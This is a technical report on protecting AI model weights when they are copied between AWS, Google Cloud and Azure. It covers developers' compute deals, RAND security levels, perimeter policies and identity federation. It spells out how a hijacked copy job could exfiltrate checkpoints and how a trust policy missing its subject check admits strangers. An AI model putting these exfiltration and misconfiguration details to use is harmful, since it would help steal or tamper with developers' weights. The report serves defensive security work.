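# Keeping AI model weights confined when training and serving use different cloud providers

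## Why one model's weights sit in several clouds

A large, trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions or even trillions of numbers until the model gives useful answers. Software then combines them with whatever a user types to compute each reply. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the Claude and ChatGPT assistants, do most of this work on computers rented from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run data centres and sell time on the machines inside. Each company rents from several providers at once, so a model trained in one provider's data centre may answer its users from the data centres of others.

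The developer therefore has to copy the weights from one cloud to another. Each new copy could be stolen, either in transit or where it is stored. Keeping weights confined means closing every exfiltration path (any route by which data can reach a place its owner does not control) while leaving open the routes the developer needs.

### Checkpoints, accounts and what a thief gets

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run so that they don't have to restart a months-long run from scratch when a machine fails. The last checkpoint, or one close to it, becomes the product.

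The files are stored in the developer's cloud organisation, the set of accounts or projects that one customer administers together at one provider. A company that uses both Amazon and Google has two cloud organisations, each with its own administrators, logins and rules. Copying a checkpoint between storage folders inside the Amazon organisation is routine, but a copy sent to Google is no longer subject to the Amazon organisation's rules, even though the same company owns both organisations.

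Weights deserve this care because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. In a study of how to protect model weights, the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compared these with an estimate of less than half a cent to run a model over a thousand tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation into which the weights fit. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

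A developer cannot get a stolen copy of its weights back, even though the original stays in place. On its own service, a developer can close a customer's account, watch for misuse and block dangerous requests, but none of these measures affects a copy running on someone else's machines. Neither does changing passwords after the theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND's notes cite a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

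### Which developers use which providers

Anthropic is the better documented of the two companies. Anthropic (2026) states that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, with Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner". It says this mix lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and gives customers a more resilient service. Choosing a chip also partly determines the cloud provider, since Trainium comes through Amazon.

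The amounts come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published the filing in October 2026, and the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the commitments by supplier.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPU equipment | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 |
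| Google | TPU capacity | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | Further TPU capacity | $125–150bn (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | NVIDIA GPUs | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA GPUs in its Azure cloud | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 |
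| Nscale | NVIDIA GPUs | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | NVIDIA GPUs | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20bn | First capacity in 2027 |

Tom's Hardware adds these up to between $782 billion and $807 billion, a total that mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November gives a larger total, $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

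The dollar amounts are a poor guide to where weights sit today, because much of this capacity does not exist yet and the Broadcom and AMD lines cover equipment, not the buildings that will house it. But the list does show that Anthropic will have many hosts for a long time. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the machines, and those three contracts run to 2033 or 2036, so it is not going to move to a single cloud for the sake of security.

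The sums are also still rising. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, listed $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. A month later, the public version listed $120.5 billion and $44.9 billion. Anthropic is starting to set up its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but outside partners will secure the property and power and manage the sites, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

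For OpenAI the record is weaker. The company has no public filing of its own, as AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) points out, so its figures come from company statements and press reports. A German stock-market article, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), gives a tally as of 4 December 2026:

- Oracle, about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027
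- Microsoft, $250 billion for Azure
- Amazon, $138 billion
- CoreWeave, up to $22.4 billion across three contracts
- Cerebras, a chip designer, more than $20 billion

That comes to more than $730 billion, though many of the amounts are ceilings rather than guaranteed spending. Smaller hosts keep joining, such as TensorWave, which signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in November for 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity. The capacity is spread over several data centres and expected to open from the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Amazon and Microsoft each sell computing capacity to both developers, which compete with each other and, in part, with these two hosts.

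### When the weights have to cross

The plainest case is the step from training to serving. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not keep separate machines for each purpose. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Forlini reports that it has built what it calls an orchestration layer, software that assigns each job to particular chips at a particular provider. Demand exceeds what Anthropic can supply, so it has good reason to serve from any provider with spare capacity. But this software can send a user's question to a machine in Google's data centre only if the weights are already there. Each provider whose machines serve a given Claude model must therefore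 have a copy of that model's weights on its premises, though Anthropic has not said so in these terms.

Training can also involve more than one provider. Amazon has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, for training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*, but Anthropic also trains on TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. This could work in several ways. Anthropic might train separate models at separate providers, so that no weights would have to move between clouds until serving. It might give a model its long first training in one cloud and refine it in another, which would mean moving a whole checkpoint between them. Or a single run might span two clouds, with machines on each side exchanging updates to the weights for weeks. This last arrangement would be the hardest to confine, because the boundary would have to stay open throughout the run and there would be no single file to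 inspect and approve. It is unclear from Anthropic's public statements which of these it does.

Developers also deliver models to cloud providers' own platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, where the providers' customers can use models from several developers. Claude is on all three, and Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the three providers' clouds. If the platform runs the model itself, the weights leave the developer's cloud organisation and enter a system that the provider operates. But the provider could instead pass each request to servers that the developer runs elsewhere, so copies of the weights cannot be counted from platform listings alone.

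### How large the files are

Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, a parameter being a single learned number. If the developer stores each one in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, the weights come to

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

A serving cloud needs that file. Developers can make serving cheaper by rounding the weights more coarsely, and at 8 bits per parameter the same model shrinks to 1 TB.

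A checkpoint that can resume training is much bigger. The optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, keeps records about every parameter, and without them the run cannot pick up properly where it stopped. One common arrangement stores, for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the same weight
- 4 bytes for a running average of the recent gradients, which are the signals that tell the optimiser which way to move the weight
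- 4 bytes for a running average of the squares of those gradients

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB for the whole model. The 14-byte figure is an assumption, because optimisers differ in what they store. A run that saved fifty such checkpoints would fill 700 TB.

A thief who only wants to use the model can ignore the optimiser's records and take the 2 TB of weights. In 2024, RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and argued that their size makes theft easier to notice and prevent. That is true for a company whose weights never leave one building, but less so for a developer that routinely sends terabytes between clouds, because large outgoing transfers are ordinary there.

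### Who might take a copy

The most familiar attackers are outside criminals, who steal passwords, trick employees and exploit outdated software. State intelligence services can do all of that and also develop attacks for a particular target, place a recruit inside a company or tamper with its equipment before delivery. The developer's own employees are already inside, and some have legitimate access to the weights. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The last group is the cloud provider's staff, who run the machines that hold the weights and work for a different company, sometimes one that sells a competing model.

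A second cloud helps nearly all of these attackers because it gives them another set of logins to steal and puts the files within reach of another company's staff. One of the 38 ways to attack a developer's weights in RAND's catalogue is through additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. One of the first measures RAND (2024) urged on developers in its summary of the study was to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. The purchase commitments make this harder because they prevent a developer from keeping the number of providers small, though it can still limit the number of copies at each one.

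To define how much protection is enough, RAND sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, each with all the capacities of the one below it, and set five security levels, each of which requires a system to withstand the corresponding category. SL1, which an average technology company already has, stops amateurs. SL2 stops professionals who go after easy targets. SL3 covers a broad category that includes capable criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. SL4 and SL5 are for states, and SL5 covers only the rare operations to which a major power commits its best people and a great deal of money. RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts and rough averages of their opinions. The experts agreed far more closely about the weaker attackers than about states, so the upper levels are less certain.

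On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a summary carried by Daily Sabah, said that it could not independently verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its requests for comment. A Greek account of the story in newmoney adds that the rating measures how well the defences would hold, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

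Two anonymous sources are thin support, but others have said much the same on the record. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached that level of protection. The companies' exact security level remains uncertain. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks, which is difficult for a company that has to send its weights to half a dozen hosts and keep the model online at all of them.

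The companies have published very little about how they move weights between clouds. Anthropic's announcements of its chip deals name providers, chips and quantities, and press coverage of its S-1 adds prices, contract terms and the orchestration layer. Neither these sources nor the reports of OpenAI's contracts explain how a checkpoint gets from one provider to another, who holds the encryption keys on the way, or who has to approve the copy. A fuller account may exist in a security paper or a customer contract, but the announcements and press reports leave outsiders to infer how the developers move their weights, mostly from the cloud providers' documentation of their own services.

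## Why no data perimeter covers two cloud providers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure each offer policies, documented in detail, for keeping a customer's data inside its own accounts. These policies, which AWS calls a data perimeter, allow access only between the customer's trusted identities, resources and networks. A company that trains a model on AWS and serves it from Google can build one perimeter in each cloud. It cannot join the two because of the way perimeters evaluate access, so neither covers the transfer of a checkpoint from AWS to Google.

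### How a perimeter decides

To read a stored file or start a machine in a cloud, a program sends the provider a request. The provider looks up who sent the request, which resource it involves and which network it came from. It checks these facts against the policies the customer has written, then carries out or refuses the request. Files are stored in buckets, named containers that each belong to one account, so the provider can always tell which account owns a file.

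On AWS, policies refer to these facts through named values called condition keys. The key `aws:PrincipalOrgID` identifies the requester's cloud organisation, `aws:ResourceOrgID` the organisation that owns the resource, and `aws:SourceVpc` the private network the request came through. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* lists six objectives that a customer can meet with keys like these, two each for identities, resources and networks. One resource objective is that the company's identities can reach only trusted resources, and the other is that the same limit applies to everything on the company's network.

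AWS describes the kind of leak that the resource rules should stop. An employee also has a personal AWS account, creates a bucket there and sets it to accept uploads made with work credentials. The employee can then copy company data straight into it. The company can block this with a single rule, which in plain words comes to:

> Deny every action on every resource, unless `aws:ResourceOrgID` is the company's own organisation ID.

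The company does not have to know that the personal bucket exists, because AWS records which organisation owns each bucket. The rule also refuses buckets in accounts that belong to no organisation. If the company needs to send files to a business partner on AWS, it can exempt the partner's bucket by name and also check the owner's account number. The account number matters because a stranger could create a bucket with the same name if the partner deletes the original.

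A rule of this kind, which AWS calls a service control policy, applies only to identities in the company's own organisation, so it does not restrict an employee who uses personal credentials on a company machine. The company can also attach a policy to its VPC endpoint, the connection from its private network to AWS services. That policy can cover any identity, as AWS's *Perimeter overview* explains, but it applies only to requests that travel through the endpoint.

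Google's equivalent, VPC Service Controls, puts a perimeter around projects, which customers use to group their resources. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines the two terms by the direction of the request, regardless of which way the data moves. If someone outside the perimeter downloads a checkpoint from a bucket inside it, that counts as ingress, even though the data is leaving. Egress covers requests that involve something inside the perimeter and a resource outside it, such as copying data from a bucket inside to one outside.

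Google can also decide requests that involve two perimeters. Suppose a program and bucket A are inside one perimeter, and bucket B is inside another. Before the program can copy files in both directions, three rules must be in place:

- Perimeter A has an egress rule that allows access to bucket B.
- Perimeter B has an egress rule that allows access to bucket A.
- Perimeter B has an ingress rule that admits the program.

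Google can check all three because it holds both buckets and both sets of rules.

Microsoft calls its version a network security perimeter. It groups platform services such as storage accounts and key vaults, and it starts in a transition mode that lets administrators study existing traffic. Once an administrator switches it to enforced mode, Azure refuses all public traffic across the boundary unless a rule allows it. Inbound rules can specify an Azure subscription (an administrative unit within Azure) or a range of IP addresses, while outbound rules can specify only hostnames. Microsoft says traffic that arrives through a private endpoint is exempt, and considers it highly secure.

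### A checkpoint leaves AWS

Suppose the company has trained a model on AWS and wants to serve it from Google. A job running on the company's AWS machines has to copy the checkpoint from the company's AWS bucket to its Google bucket.

The job first requests the checkpoint from AWS. The job's identity and the bucket both belong to the company's organisation, and the request comes from the company's private network. The request meets every condition, so AWS returns the checkpoint, which is now in the memory of the job's machine.

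Next the job opens an encrypted connection to Google and uploads the file. This request goes to Google, so AWS has nothing to evaluate. The rule that denies every action on every outside resource doesn't apply, because "every action" means every AWS action. AWS handles the upload as ordinary network traffic, like a visit to a website.

Google does properly check the upload of a legitimate copy, but only at the receiving end. If the company's Google bucket is inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, an ingress rule has to admit the copy job, and the bucket's own permissions have to let the job write.

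Suppose a thief takes over the job and changes only the bucket it writes to. AWS still allows the read. The upload goes to a bucket in the thief's own Google account, where the thief's policies allow it. The company's Google perimeter does not apply, because neither the job nor the thief's bucket is inside it. The job can obtain Google credentials by federation, which means exchanging proof of its AWS identity for them. The company may have limited those credentials to the right bucket, but the thief can bring others. The thief therefore gets the checkpoint even though both providers have applied their rules correctly.

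A company that trains on Google's TPUs and serves from AWS has the same problem in the other direction. VPC Service Controls applies only to calls to Google Cloud services, so it doesn't block an upload to an AWS bucket. Azure's perimeter covers certain platform services but not virtual machines, so its outbound rules don't apply to uploads from a job on an Azure virtual machine either.

### One hostname for every Google customer

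The upload still has to leave the company's AWS network, and the company can put a filter at the exit. A common type of filter allows connections only to hostnames on a list. It would stop the thief from sending the checkpoint to a private server, but it cannot block Google's storage, because the legitimate copy has to go there.

Google Cloud's *Request endpoints* gives this address for an upload through the JSON API, the interface that Google's own command-line storage tool uses:

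`https://storage.googleapis.com/upload/storage/v1/b/BUCKET_NAME/o`

The hostname, `storage.googleapis.com`, is the same for every Google customer. The bucket's name is in the path, which encryption hides from any equipment between the job and Google. A filter that does not decrypt the traffic can detect little more than the hostname and the number of bytes, so it cannot distinguish a 2 TB upload to the company's bucket from a 2 TB upload to a thief's bucket.

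Google's XML API offers a way round this, because it accepts addresses that start with the bucket's name, in the form `BUCKET_NAME.storage.googleapis.com`. The company could rewrite its copying job to use only this form, permit that one hostname and block plain `storage.googleapis.com`. This would be a real improvement, but it would be fragile. Google's command-line tool would stop working from that network unless someone reconfigured it. The filter would rely on the hostname that the job itself puts in its opening message. It also could not check the account number behind a bucket, as AWS can for a partner's bucket, so it would go on permitting uploads if the company deleted the bucket and a stranger later took the name. Private endpoints, which give a provider's storage an address inside the customer's own network, are another partial remedy.

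The company can learn more by decrypting its own outgoing traffic. A proxy, a server that relays requests on behalf of other machines, can open each request, read the full address and compare the bucket's name with a list. Google also offers a feature called organisation restrictions, which checks the owner as well. According to Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions*, it works like this:

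1. The company routes all outgoing traffic through the proxy, which decrypts each request to Google.
2. The proxy adds a header, a line of extra information, that lists the IDs of the Google organisations the company has authorised. If the sender has already put in such a header, the proxy overwrites it.
3. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it.
4. Google looks up which organisation the request is trying to reach and refuses it if that organisation is not on the list.

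With this in place, Google would reject the thief's upload, even if the thief used their own credentials, because the thief's bucket belongs to an organisation that the company never listed. The Google Cloud services that support the header include Cloud Storage, the Storage Transfer Service (which copies files between clouds) and the Security Token Service.

Google designed the feature for something else, though. Google Cloud describes it as a control for managed devices, such as the laptops a company issues to its staff, and does not discuss jobs on another provider's machines. Nothing in the four steps seems to depend on where the request starts, so a company could probably send its AWS jobs through such a proxy. It would need to weigh several drawbacks:

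- The proxy handles the upload in decrypted form. Unless the job has already encrypted the checkpoint itself, the proxy becomes one more place to steal it from.
- Terabytes have to pass through the proxy, so it needs a great deal of capacity.
- The header has no effect outside Google. A firewall still has to block every other destination, along with any route around the proxy.
- The check stops at the organisation. An insider could still send the checkpoint to a poorly protected bucket inside the company's own Google organisation, and take it from there.

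The company's Google perimeter should handle the last of these. Organisation restrictions and VPC Service Controls would together cover much of the path into Google. One rule would apply at the AWS end and the other at the Google end, but Google would enforce both.

### What each provider can recognise about the others

The providers' documentation shows how much of another cloud each perimeter can take into account.

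| Provider that applies the policy | Identities in another cloud | Resources in another cloud | Networks in another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Recognises an outside job only once it has exchanged its identity for an AWS one | Recognises none, because the resource keys describe AWS resources | Recognises IP addresses, but not another cloud's accounts or private networks |
| Google Cloud | Rules can name third-party identities | Rules can name AWS buckets and Azure storage containers, but only for one database service | Recognises IP addresses, but not another cloud's accounts or private networks |
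| Azure | Perimeter rules cannot name them | Outbound rules can name a hostname, but not a bucket or its owner | Recognises IP addresses, but not another cloud's accounts or private networks |

Identities are in the best state, since AWS and Google both have some way to admit a job from elsewhere. This helps let the right job in, but stopping the thief in the example from getting a file out depends most on the middle column, where the providers recognise the least.

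An IP address doesn't reliably identify the owner of the machine using it. Cloud providers share large pools of addresses among their customers, so a rule that admitted every AWS address would admit every AWS customer. The company can send its traffic through a few fixed addresses of its own and admit only those, but the rule would then admit any program that sends traffic through them, including one installed by a thief as well as the copying job.

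### What a perimeter across two clouds would need

A perimeter that spanned AWS and Google would need shared identifiers for owners and resources. When the job starts its upload, a control on the AWS side would have to verify that the Google bucket belongs to the same company. But AWS and Google use different IDs for the company's organisation, and the AWS condition keys can't match Google's. Federation already solves a similar problem for identities. AWS can sign a statement about which job is calling, and Google can check the signature. For buckets, Google would have to sign a statement of who owns the bucket, and the control on the AWS side would have to require that statement before any data left.

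The two clouds would also have to enforce the policy at both ends. AWS has to block an upload to the wrong bucket before it happens, because afterwards the thief has the file. Google has to control who reads the copy in the approved bucket. Within Google, the two-perimeter rule does both, since one provider checks everything. Between clouds, AWS would need a new control that could interpret requests to Google's storage. It would have to either decrypt its customers' traffic or make them send uploads through an AWS service built for the purpose. AWS might not want to build and maintain this for a competitor's product, though large customers might push for it.

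Labels are the hardest part. Suppose the company has tagged the checkpoint on AWS as frontier weights, for serving only. AWS stores the tag in its own records, separately from the file's contents. When the job copies the contents to Google, it creates a new file without the tag or the AWS policies that referred to it. The job could write a new tag, but Google's perimeter rules identify resources by project and do not support labels. In practice the company would put all its checkpoints in one Google project and guard that project closely. This works until somebody copies a checkpoint to a third host, where the company has to set up the protection again from scratch.

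A developer with six hosts will face that situation often, since six hosts make fifteen possible pairs. An agreement between AWS and Google alone would leave out the smaller hosts. A label that worked everywhere would have to be a part of the file itself that a thief could not remove, and every host would have to respect it. Encryption comes closest, since an encrypted file stays encrypted wherever anyone copies it.

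### How close existing tools come

Google's egress rules include a field, `externalResources`, that accepts the name of an Amazon S3 storage bucket or an Azure storage container. As of June 2026, however, Google Cloud limited the field to BigQuery Omni, a Google service that runs database queries on data held in other clouds. Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls for BigQuery* describes perimeters as an extra layer of defence for traffic between BigQuery Omni and the other cloud.

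The limit probably exists because Google's own service makes the connection to S3. Google has the bucket's name before any data moves, so it can compare the name with the customer's rules. It can't do this when a job uploads a checkpoint directly to S3. Even for BigQuery Omni, the rule identifies an S3 bucket by name, without an account number, so it has the same weakness as the hostname filter. The rule also operates only at Google's end and attaches nothing to the data.

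The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached access control across clouds at the application level. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST SP 800-207A, gives guidance for software made up of many small services spread over several clouds and a company's own data centres. "Zero trust" means that a program gets no special treatment merely because it is on the company's network. The paper also gives a practical reason to distrust IP addresses, because proxies, address translation and load balancers often hide a call's original address from the service that receives it.

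In this design, a small proxy runs beside each service and intercepts all its traffic. These proxies and the software that manages them form a service mesh. Each service has a cryptographic identity, for instance in the SPIFFE format, that does not depend on which cloud it runs in. A central system issues these identities across the company and sends the same rules to every cluster of machines. At the edge of a cluster, an egress gateway controls which calls may leave and an ingress gateway controls which may enter. The rules can be narrow, such as one that lets Service 1 call Service 2 on a single port and only to fetch what is under a single path.

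This does well on two of the three requirements. The services have names that hold in every cloud, and the company enforces its rules at both ends. Chandramouli and Butcher also insist that no traffic should be able to bypass the enforcement points, as the thief's upload does on AWS. But a bucket is not a service in the mesh, because Google runs the storage servers and the company cannot put its own proxy beside them. An egress gateway on AWS could still restrict which jobs may contact Google's storage. Unless it decrypted the traffic, though, it could not tell the company's buckets from anyone else's, because, as with any other filter, it would see only the hostname they share.

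The company could avoid this problem by running its own receiving service in Google's cloud. The job on AWS would send the checkpoint to that service, which would write it to the bucket. The AWS firewall could then block Google's storage hostname and permit only the receiving service's address, which no other Google customer shares. The company would have to build the service, make it fast enough to handle terabytes, and secure it. Chandramouli and Butcher do not discuss this arrangement, but it follows their model closely.

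The guidance does not address labels. Its policies follow the application from one environment to another, but it has no equivalent for the data. Once the receiving service has written the checkpoint to the bucket, the mesh no longer controls the file, and its safety depends on Google's own controls.

A third-party tool that manages policy for several clouds can help a company avoid mistakes. It can translate one rule into equivalent AWS, Google and Azure policies and warn when one of them no longer matches the rule. But it cannot add a check that the provider does not perform. AWS does not evaluate the upload to Google, so no AWS policy, including one written by the tool, can stop it.

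To do more, a product has to handle the traffic itself. *SSL Orchestrator Advanced Use Cases*, from the network equipment company F5, shows how to set up F5's decrypting proxy to insert Google's organisation header. F5 groups this with what it calls tenant restrictions, which limit a company's staff to approved accounts on an online service. The proxy adds the header, but Google still has to look up who owns the bucket and refuse the request. A company that also sends weights to Azure or one of the smaller hosts would need each of them to offer a similar check.

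## How a job in one cloud proves its identity to another

Before Google accepts a checkpoint from a job on AWS, the job has to prove that it belongs to the company. The company can create a long-lived secret key at Google and copy it to the AWS machine. Or it can use workload identity federation, in which the job exchanges proof of its AWS identity for a short-lived Google credential. Federation removes the long-lived key, which someone could lose or steal, but it makes Google's decision depend on the security of the company's AWS accounts.

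At Google, a stored key belongs to a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. The AWS equivalent is an access key, made up of an ID and a secret. Unless the company adds other restrictions, either key works from any machine until somebody disables it. If an engineer leaves a key in source code, a log or a backup, anyone who finds it can use it, even months later. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* calls service account keys powerful credentials that pose a security risk if customers manage them badly, and offers federation as the replacement.

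### From AWS to Google

Google accepts two kinds of proof from AWS. The older one uses `GetCallerIdentity`, an AWS request that returns the identity of whoever signed it. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* describes the exchange:

1. The job collects temporary AWS credentials for its role, an AWS identity that programs can take on for a limited time.
2. It writes a `GetCallerIdentity` request and signs it, but does not send it to AWS. The request includes the time and the name of an identity provider, which is the entry in the company's Google settings that describes its AWS account.
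3. It sends the signed request to Google's Security Token Service.
4. Google uses the request to ask AWS who signed it, and gets back the account number and the role's full name.
5. Google compares these with the company's settings and returns an access token.

The AWS secret key never reaches Google. The job can present the access token directly to the storage bucket, or exchange it for a second token that lets it act as a Google service account. The second token lasts an hour by default, and to extend that, a company has to change a policy for its whole Google organisation.

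The newer method is outbound identity federation, which AWS (2025) announced in November of that year. The job asks AWS for a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed file of statements called claims, and sends it to Google. AWS's *Understanding token claims* gives the full list of claims, of which these four matter most:

| Claim | What AWS puts in it | What Google does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | A web address unique to the company's AWS account | Compares it with the address in the company's settings, and uses AWS's public keys to check the signature |
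| Audience (`aud`) | The receiver that the job named in its request | Checks that it matches the company's identity provider |
| Subject (`sub`) | The full name of the job's role | Turns it into an identity to which the company can grant access |
| Expiry (`exp`) | A time between one minute and one hour ahead, or five minutes by default | Rejects the token after that time |

The token from AWS can also identify the organisation, the machine that requested it and the private network to which AWS delivered the machine's credentials. Google can check these details, so the company could refuse a token that has the right role but was requested from an unapproved machine.

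Outbound federation is off until an administrator enables it for an account, and the company can then control who requests tokens and for whom. According to AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies*, a policy can restrict a token's audience, lifetime and signing method, and the company can apply these limits across its organisation. AWS also logs every token request. These controls don't cover the older method, which requires no changes to the AWS account, so a company that relies on them should remove any identity provider of the older type from its Google settings.

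The job has to request a token signed with RS256, the only signing algorithm that AWS and Google Cloud have in common. AWS signs with RS256 or ES384, according to *GetWebIdentityToken*, while Google Cloud requires RS256 or ES256, according to *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers*. AWS's sample policy requires ES384, so an engineer who copies it unchanged will get tokens that Google cannot accept.

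AWS lets a job name up to ten audiences in one token. If a token names several hosts as audiences, any host that receives it could present it to another host on the list and pass as the job. A company with six hosts can prevent this by using a separate token for each host.

### From Google to AWS

A company that trains on Google's TPUs and serves from AWS needs the exchange to run the other way. Johannes Passing describes it in *Authenticating to AWS by using a Google Cloud service account and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* (2021):

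1. The company attaches a service account to the Google machine on which the job runs.
2. The job requests an ID token, a JWT signed by Google, and chooses the audience itself.
3. It sends the token to AWS with the name of the role it wants to use.
4. AWS verifies the token and compares its claims with the role's trust policy, the document that specifies who may use the role.
5. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token.

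These credentials last for one hour by default, according to AWS. The job can request any duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which the company can set from one to twelve hours.

A Google token contains both an audience, `aud`, and an authorised party, `azp`, which identifies the service account. When `azp` is present, AWS stores it under the condition key `accounts.google.com:aud` and moves the real audience to `accounts.google.com:oaud`. A policy that checks for the audience under `accounts.google.com:aud` will therefore reject the legitimate job, and an engineer in a hurry might respond by removing conditions until the job works.

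A job on an Azure virtual machine follows the same pattern. It uses a managed identity, which requires no stored password, to request a token from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. Google then checks the token's issuer address, which contains the company's own Entra ID number, its audience, which the company has registered, and its subject, which identifies the managed identity.

### One trust policy, and the same policy with a line missing

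Suppose the job on Google has to deliver checkpoints to one AWS bucket, `serving-weights`. The company creates a role for the purpose and gives it this trust policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OneCheckpointJob",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {"Federated": "accounts.google.com"},
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
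        "accounts.google.com:sub": "100200300400500600700",
        "accounts.google.com:oaud": "checkpoint-delivery"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `sub` line contains the service account's ID number. The number is safer than the email address because, as Passing points out, someone who deletes a service account and recreates it gets the same address but a new number. A separate permissions policy lets the role perform one action, `s3:PutObject`, on objects in `serving-weights`. Together the two policies restrict the role to one job and one destination, provided that nothing else runs under that service account.

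If someone deletes the `sub` line, the policy still requires Google's signature and the audience `checkpoint-delivery`. However, Google lets any service account request a token for any audience, so a stranger can open a Google Cloud account, create a service account and request a token that meets both requirements. AWS then lets the stranger assume the role. The stranger does need to know the role's name and the audience, but companies don't usually guard these the way they guard passwords.

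The stranger can't download the weights, because the role can only write. But the stranger could overwrite the checkpoint with an altered one, which the company might then serve to its users. If the company had also given the role permission to read, perhaps so that the job could check its own upload, they could download everything in the bucket.

An intermediate setting has been available since February 2026, when AWS began to support a claim containing the number of the Google organisation an identity belongs to (AWS, 2026).

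| What the policy checks | Who can use the role |
|---|---|
| Subject and audience | Anyone who can obtain a token for that one service account |
| Organisation number only | Any identity in the company's Google organisation |
| Audience only | A service account belonging to any Google Cloud customer |

One of AWS's sample policies checks only the organisation number. This blocks jobs from outside the organisation, but it would admit an intern's test program as well as the copying job, so the policy is too loose for protecting weights.

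The organisation number is more useful as a second barrier. The company can put it in a resource control policy, a rule that applies to resources in all its AWS accounts, to refuse Google identities from any other organisation. If someone then deletes the `sub` line from one role, the role is exposed only to the company's own identities. AWS checks the number during the exchange but does not keep it for later requests, so the rule has to apply to the exchange rather than to the bucket.

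### Mistakes that providers and researchers have documented

The missing line is dangerous because every Google customer's tokens have the same issuer. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists some shared issuers, such as GitHub, GitLab and Terraform Cloud, for which AWS refuses a new trust policy unless the policy checks a specified claim. Google is not on the list, so AWS would probably accept the loosened policy above. Even for the listed services, AWS does not apply the requirement to an existing policy until somebody edits it.

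Tokens from AWS are safer in this respect because each AWS account has its own issuer address. If the company forgets to check the subject on the Google side, it may admit the wrong job from its own AWS account, but not one from another AWS customer's account.

Google can check an incoming identity at two points. The identity provider can have a condition that a credential must meet, and the bucket's permissions determine what the resulting identity can do. Without a condition, Google Cloud accepts every valid credential from the issuer, and the bucket's permissions are the only check. *No Conditions Workload Identity Pool Provider*, an entry in the security company Aqua Security's catalogue of configuration errors, recommends adding a condition, such as one that admits only code from the customer's own GitHub organisation. Google now enforces something similar in at least some cases. In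 *GitHub and workload-identity-pools providers create-oidc INVALID_ARGUMENT error*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google rejected a GitHub identity provider because its condition did not refer to any of GitHub's claims.

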